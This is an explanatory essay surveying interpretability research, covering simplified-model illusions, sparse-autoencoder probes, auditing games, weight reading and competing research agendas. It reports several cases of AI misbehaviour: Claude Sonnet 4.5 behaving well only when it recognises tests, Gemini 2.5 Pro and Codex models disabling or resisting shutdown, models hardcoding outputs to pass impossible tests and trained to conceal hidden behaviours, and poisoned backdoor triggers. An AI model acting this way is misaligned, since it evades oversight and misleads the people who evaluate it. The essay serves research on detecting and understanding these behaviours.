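Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new data. They trained small transformers to complete strings containing 20 kinds of bracket, then simplified the attention step in the second layer.

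One simplification compressed the numbers that determine attention down to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the compressed network made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed network often disagreed with it. An analyst who relied on the compressed version would have wrongly expected the original to fail on some of these inputs.

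Another simplification made the network attend only to the token with the highest score. The simplified network matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. This time the analyst would have expected the original to fail less often than it did.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying only one attention head, which was especially important for repeating names from earlier in the code, reduced agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap.

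These compression methods keep whatever accounts for most of the variation on familiar inputs. A feature that is rare or weak on those inputs looks like noise, even if the network depends on it for other inputs. In the bracket networks, compression seemed to keep coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lose finer ones.

This is a problem for any account that leaves out detail. Whether a detail matters depends on the range of inputs, just as h3 is irrelevant as long as b is positive. The identity for the maximum also leaves out detail, but algebra proves that the missing detail never matters. Most accounts of large models are supported by measurements rather than proof. For example, Goodfire's researchers found that deleting most of the experts' activations raised a language model's loss only slightly, but the loss is an average, so the model's behaviour could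 still have changed a lot on unusual inputs.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into the same problem on a practical task. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that redescribes a model's activations as a combination of a few features. They hoped a detector built from a few such features would work well on unfamiliar data, because it would respond to the relevant concept rather than to accidental patterns in the training examples.

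Researchers tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous sentence contains. The unfamiliar test data came from different collections than the training data and disguised requests in different ways.

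A plain linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Detectors based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Detectors based on about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, these scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The information the autoencoder dropped therefore mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

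Other results support this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, including spotting misleading patterns in data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, of which the autoencoders recovered only 9%.

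Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the DeepMind experiment does not test whether an autoencoder has found the model's real concepts, because even a perfect list of them might not produce detectors that work better on new data. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that such a large gap still suggested that the features were not the right concepts.

Marks has a point, because harmful intent is a category that people apply to requests, and the model may sort requests differently. Predicting whether the model will refuse would test more directly whether anyone understands it. But a safety team needs to detect the categories that people care about, and the plain probe did that better. The autoencoder was more useful for checking the data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions.

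### Auditing with and without the internals

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four teams, and three discovered that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. This result does not show how much the weights helped. Marks, who worked on the game, later said that searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative.

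In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of different tools separately. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each attempt, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

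| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper writes many openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table uses the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five such tools, including sparse autoencoders. The tools helped most, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made little difference to models that had learned from example conversations, and with tougher training against confessing they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points.

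One hidden behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts on one model. An autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 attempts. When a helper wrote texts for the model to continue, the agent found it in 15.

Relevant evidence did not always lead to the right guess. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding and never used those features to form a prediction it could test.

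Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a more capable investigator might make better use of such clues. The hidden behaviours may also be unusually easy to find with internal tools, because the researchers added them through narrow training. These results are a reason to compare internal tools with careful questioning, not just with an ordinary chat.

### Reading weights as text

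An investigator who can question a model may learn about its behaviour by watching it. In November 2026, several groups prevented this by giving language models only another network's weights. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers at MIT reported that the AI model Astra, without tools, could name the game that each of four small networks had learned to play.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of several image classifiers as text, about 125,000 weights for each. Claude could not run the classifiers or any other code. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of photographs in ten classes, Claude identified the dataset. It also noticed from the last layer's weights that the outputs formed two groups, which were the vehicle classes and the animal classes.

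Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude found the vehicle group in its new position, but it named the classes as if they were still in their usual order. It labelled the car and truck outputs as deer and horses, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

Another classifier sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude named the output for trees "frog" and was 70% confident that the network sorted photographs of animals. Anyone who used that description to predict the network's output for a picture of a forest would have been badly wrong.

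Claude correctly inferred some things from the numbers alone, such as that some networks had received only about three training updates, but it seems to have filled in the meanings from memory. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be infeasible for any reader, so the study is evidence about unaided reading, not about what the weights contain. Network size seems to matter a great deal. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

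In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play three games that were not in the MIT study. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But its explanation wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, so it would have mispredicted what the network does when the player is beside a mole. A simple heat map of the first layer's weights also shows where the holes are, though not how to hit a mole.

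Astra did better in one of three attempts at a shooting game in which the player never leaves the middle row. It saw that "up" and "down" had strong weights, reasoned that they must do something other than move the player, and correctly inferred that they fire at targets above and below. It gave this inference only 64% confidence, and missed it in the other two attempts.

### What researchers have predicted in advance

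The most complete success in these studies involved a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into ordinary code. Both could use programs to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, the network was unusually easy to read, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and they carried out a plan that Astra had devised beforehand.

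*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* found a similar divide across a much wider set of tasks, including building and repairing networks as well as analysing them. Astra could write programs and run each network up to 50 times. It passed all 448 tests in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of 742 that depended on how a network would behave on unseen real data. Nearly all its failures involved trained weights. The researchers counted a failure only if they had a permitted method that worked, so the failed tasks were all solvable. A newer version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so the gap may be closing.

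For trained networks, the successful predictions have mostly been narrower, such as which of two rules a small transformer will follow. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and others, who inspected a language model's attention patterns during a counting task and used them to design a "visual illusion", an input that made the model fail in the specific way they intended. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a correlation across many networks, because the researchers used one model's mechanism to predict a mistake it had not yet made.

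Hidden behaviours in language models have been much harder to predict from weights. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then gave Astra the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one as text. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it at the end. It never found the keyword or predicted the gibberish.

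## What should interpretability aim for?

Failures to find hidden behaviours have intensified a disagreement about what interpretability should prioritise. Researchers with full access to a network can read every number in it, but they can't expect to explain them all soon, so they have to decide which information to extract.

### Enough to solve the problem

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would seek only as much understanding as particular safety problems required, and judge its progress by whether it solved those problems.

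Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour (conduct its developers did not want, such as blackmail) fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations linked to being tested, called a *steering vector*. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, although nobody had explained how the model recognises a test.

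The vector might also have contained something that made the model misbehave, which would make the 8% partly an artefact. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

Reverse-engineering had disappointed the team for several reasons. Learned features never reproduced a model's activations closely, and larger sets of features kept revealing concepts that smaller sets had left in the reconstruction error. When researchers deleted one part of a model, other parts often compensated. Current systems also reason at length, use tools and sample tokens at random, so a single forward pass is only a small part of what they do.

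The team now starts from a long-term goal and chooses a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the model it started from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. They guessed that training had taught the reasoning model when to backtrack more than how to do it. They then had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

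Nanda's team also tries the simplest methods first, even if those methods ignore the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

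This approach deliberately leaves much of a network unexplained. Google DeepMind's researchers think networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are content to ignore the messy part or put limits on its effect. The approach would fail if success on proxy tasks stopped carrying over to the real goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do well on a test and still miss strategic deception.

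*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that requiring researchers to beat simple baselines selects for work that beats them rather than work that produces understanding. The Sonnet 4.5 example gives this objection some support, because Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research.

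*In Defense of Curiosity*, a 2025 post by the interpretability researcher David Bau, also defends open-ended research. Bau writes that the Venetian Senate doubled Galileo's salary for a telescope that could show distant ships, but that Galileo changed astronomy by pointing it at the sky out of curiosity. After a reader objected that Galileo had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of the time, Bau revised the post to give more of that background. The revised story is closer to Nanda's position, because Galileo had a question that the observations could help answer.

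Richard Ngo, commenting on the announcement, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with many of its ideas, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity and argues only that the field has too few pragmatists.

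### Circuits that are necessary and sufficient

Days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal Nanda's team had dropped. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) wants to extract circuits that are both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, like the one Gao's team found for closing quotation marks.

Gao compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly and quickly exposes mistaken assumptions. But it is useful largely because the programmer knows what each variable is supposed to hold. A complete trace is like a debugger for a program whose variables have no names, so Gao's research programme must also work out what each variable represents.

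Gao also argues that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao's programme also has measures of progress. One demanding test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces activations with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have thought of. Gao therefore proposes starting with weaker tests and making them stricter as the methods improve.

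Circuits have become much smaller. The "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small contained 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain roughly as complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, as Gao acknowledges, the team trained its own models to be simple, so the improvement does not come only from better analysis.

Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2. This gives up some immediate usefulness for a goal that Gao admits may be impossible. The programme would fail if scores on the strictest tests stayed at zero, or if understanding one model did not make the next larger model easier to understand.

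One reader replied that no person could keep in mind all the detail that an AI system learns from the world. Looking up details only when a question arises does not solve this, because a perfect answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable.

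Another reader defended Gao, arguing that simpler methods may stop working once developers rely on them. Training a model against an internal sign of bad behaviour tends to make the sign harder to detect without stopping the behaviour. Someone who understood what caused the sign could correct the cause instead.

### Representations, beliefs and goals

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers earlier in 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that researchers who study neurons and circuits start at the wrong level. They pointed out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they said, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

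They also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model, performed one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, the parts of the model they had identified performed less well.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that we can learn less from single parts than from how the whole network is organised. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 is a similar pattern, so Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Nanda's team about tools less than their essays suggest.

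Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that real MRI scans show which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. They accept losing that level of detail.

The best argument that advocates of reading representations make against circuits is that compressing a model loses its edge cases, where the risks often are. But the same argument applies to their method, because a single pattern for honesty leaves out even more than a circuit does. The method would fail if a model behaved dangerously while the readings of its representations looked normal.

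The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a different high-level target in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). We usually explain what people do by what they believe and want, and Chalmers thinks we should explain AI systems in a similar way. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, or recording a system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time.

Explaining a network's behaviour takes more than a list of active concepts. If a feature for explosives is active while a chatbot answers a question, the chatbot might be treating the user as a bomb-maker or as a mining engineer, and it might be trying to help or to refuse. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation, since it showed "nine" but not the statement that 3² is nine.

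A thought log would leave out how the network produces its beliefs and goals, so two networks with quite different circuits could have the same log. Chalmers's proposal would be in doubt if equally good methods produced conflicting logs for one system, or if the entries did not help anyone predict what the system would do next. The proposal also may not suit every network, since it is hard to say what goals the three-neuron network would have.

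### Explaining how training works

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) would explain training first. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they observe that researchers can record every weight and activation throughout training, as well as the rule that changes the weights. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, not to hidden information. They propose a theory called *learning mechanics*, which would predict broad properties of training and of the resulting networks.

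The theory already has some practical successes. Engineers have to choose a *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With the usual set-up, the best rate falls as networks get wider, and searching for it on a large network is expensive. Theorists worked out how the settings should change with width, writing the learning rate as

learning rate = η₀ × widthᶜ,

where η₀ does not depend on the network's size and the theory supplies the exponent c. With the right scaling, the best η₀ hardly changes with width, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

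Lillicrap and Kording suggested that we might understand a network through its training recipe. Learning mechanics would add the missing predictions about what a recipe produces. Some evidence suggests that such predictions are possible. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise, which suggests that many design details have little effect on what a network learns.

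Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts averages. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map the size of the world. They expect their theory to break down for many small or hand-made networks, which would probably include the three-neuron one. Such a theory might predict that most classifiers trained on certain photographs will rely on snow to recognise wolves, but not whether a particular one does. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory would not be enough on its own to work out what a network's parts mean. They hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

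The theory should be easier to refute than most of the alternatives because it has to make numerical predictions. It would fail if those predictions held only in simplified settings. One finding that supports the theory is that different networks seem to develop similar internal representations, but recent work shows that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

### Can people understand what matters?

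Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise, or do well on data it has not seen. They call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Gao's programme relies on it most. Nanda's team needs it only for the parts of a network that are relevant to a task. ARC hardly needs it, because ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use.

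Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that networks may also memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. This makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can say that anything nobody understands is one of those rules. To test it fairly, researchers would first have to show that a network generalises to new data, and then see whether anyone can explain how.

The failures so far are weak evidence against the principle. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked messy until researchers listed the numbers in the right order. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford responds to the view that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, so quickly that they become useless. Researchers could get better evidence by fixing a standard of faithfulness and measuring the shortest explanation they can find that meets it in larger and larger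 models. A steep rise in length would count against the principle, though researchers might have missed shorter explanations.

The clearest counterexample would be a network that generalises well and has an accurate explanation that nobody can follow, even after long study. An AI agent might find such an explanation, like the hundred million rules in the earlier example. But people can learn new concepts, so they may later understand what they cannot follow now. Bau wants far more research on this and points to work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

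### Known faults and rare dangers

How much of a network we need to explain depends on the purpose of the explanation. A safety team may know that a model does something wrong and want to stop it, or it may have seen nothing wrong but want to be sure that the model will never do something catastrophic in an untested situation.

| What researchers extract | Fixing a known fault | Ruling out a rare danger |
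|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve a task (Nanda's team) | Often sufficient | Only if they can limit the effect of the rest |
| Necessary and sufficient circuits (Gao) | Useful, but often more than the job needs | Possible in principle, if the circuits hold for every input |
| High-level representations (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | Often sufficient | Unlikely, because they leave out edge cases |
| Beliefs and goals (Chalmers) | Useful if a mistaken belief or unwanted goal is to blame | Only if the log is complete and also covers future situations |
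| Laws of training (Simon and colleagues) | Could suggest better data or settings | Could show that a danger is unlikely to arise, but not that one network lacks it |

A partial explanation is often enough to fix a known fault, because the input that revealed the fault can also test the repair. If the three-neuron network starts returning 3 on the input (−1, −4), an engineer can find that h3 has stopped working, repair it and run the same input again without knowing the identity for the maximum.

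They do need to check for side effects, and they shouldn't assume that the same fix will work elsewhere. For example, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given the instruction that made Gemini accept it.

A claim that a model is free of some rare danger covers every input, and there is no known failure to test. An explanation of 99% of the model's behaviour may be worthless if the danger lies in the other 1%. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, and no realistic way to provide the robust guarantees that some people want.

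Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach to anyone whose main goal is to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. Full understanding would help, but the tests Gao's team uses now would not provide such a guarantee. They show that a circuit performs a task on ordinary examples when the rest of the model is held at its average activations. If one unusual phrase triggered dangerous behaviour through the rest of the model, that phrase probably wouldn't appear in those examples.

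A partial explanation can rule out a danger if we can set a limit on how much the unexplained part affects the output. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth neuron to the three-neuron network, and nobody knows what it is for. If we can tell from the weights that it never changes the output by more than 0.1, then the output is always within 0.1 of the larger number. Nanda's team is willing either to limit the effect of a network's messy parts or to ignore them, but ignoring them doesn't rule out a danger. Compact proofs set limits of this kind, but the limits became too loose to be useful when errors accumulated over several steps.

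Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Barez and colleagues describe a study by O'Brien and others, who removed material about biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained resistant to acquiring the dangerous capability after further training on 300 million tokens of such material. Developers who filter the data don't have to find the knowledge among the weights, but a model might still look it up with a search tool.

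### When AI agents do the analysis

The comparison so far has assumed that people do most of the work. AI agents can already label features and search for circuits, and more capable ones could greatly reduce the human effort Gao's programme requires. One reader who defended the programme thought research that looks very limited today could still become useful with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

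Using agents makes it harder to know whether the explanations are right. Barez and colleagues warn that an agent with a systematic flaw can repeat the same mistake across every feature it analyses. It may also report mainly the results that support its explanations. If developers then use those explanations to improve the models that do the analysis, the errors could reinforce themselves.

Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of the explanations, such as 5%. This would give a good estimate of how often the agent is wrong, but if there is one serious mistake among a million explanations, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it. They also suggest planting misleading features to see whether the agent is fooled, but this tests only the kinds of deception that the testers think of. Asking the model about itself cannot establish that it has no hidden goals.

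Agents are easiest to use on known faults, because a team can test a proposed repair regardless of where it came from. For rare dangers, an agent would have to produce evidence that people can check without trusting the agent. This evidence could be a proof that a small, well-understood program can verify, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. The team would still need a precise definition of the danger, which is much easier to write for an unsafe aircraft manoeuvre than for deception.

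With such a proof, people could know that a model would never do a certain thing, even if they didn't understand why. That might satisfy a safety team, but it would do little to improve human insight, which Bau considers the field's most important purpose.
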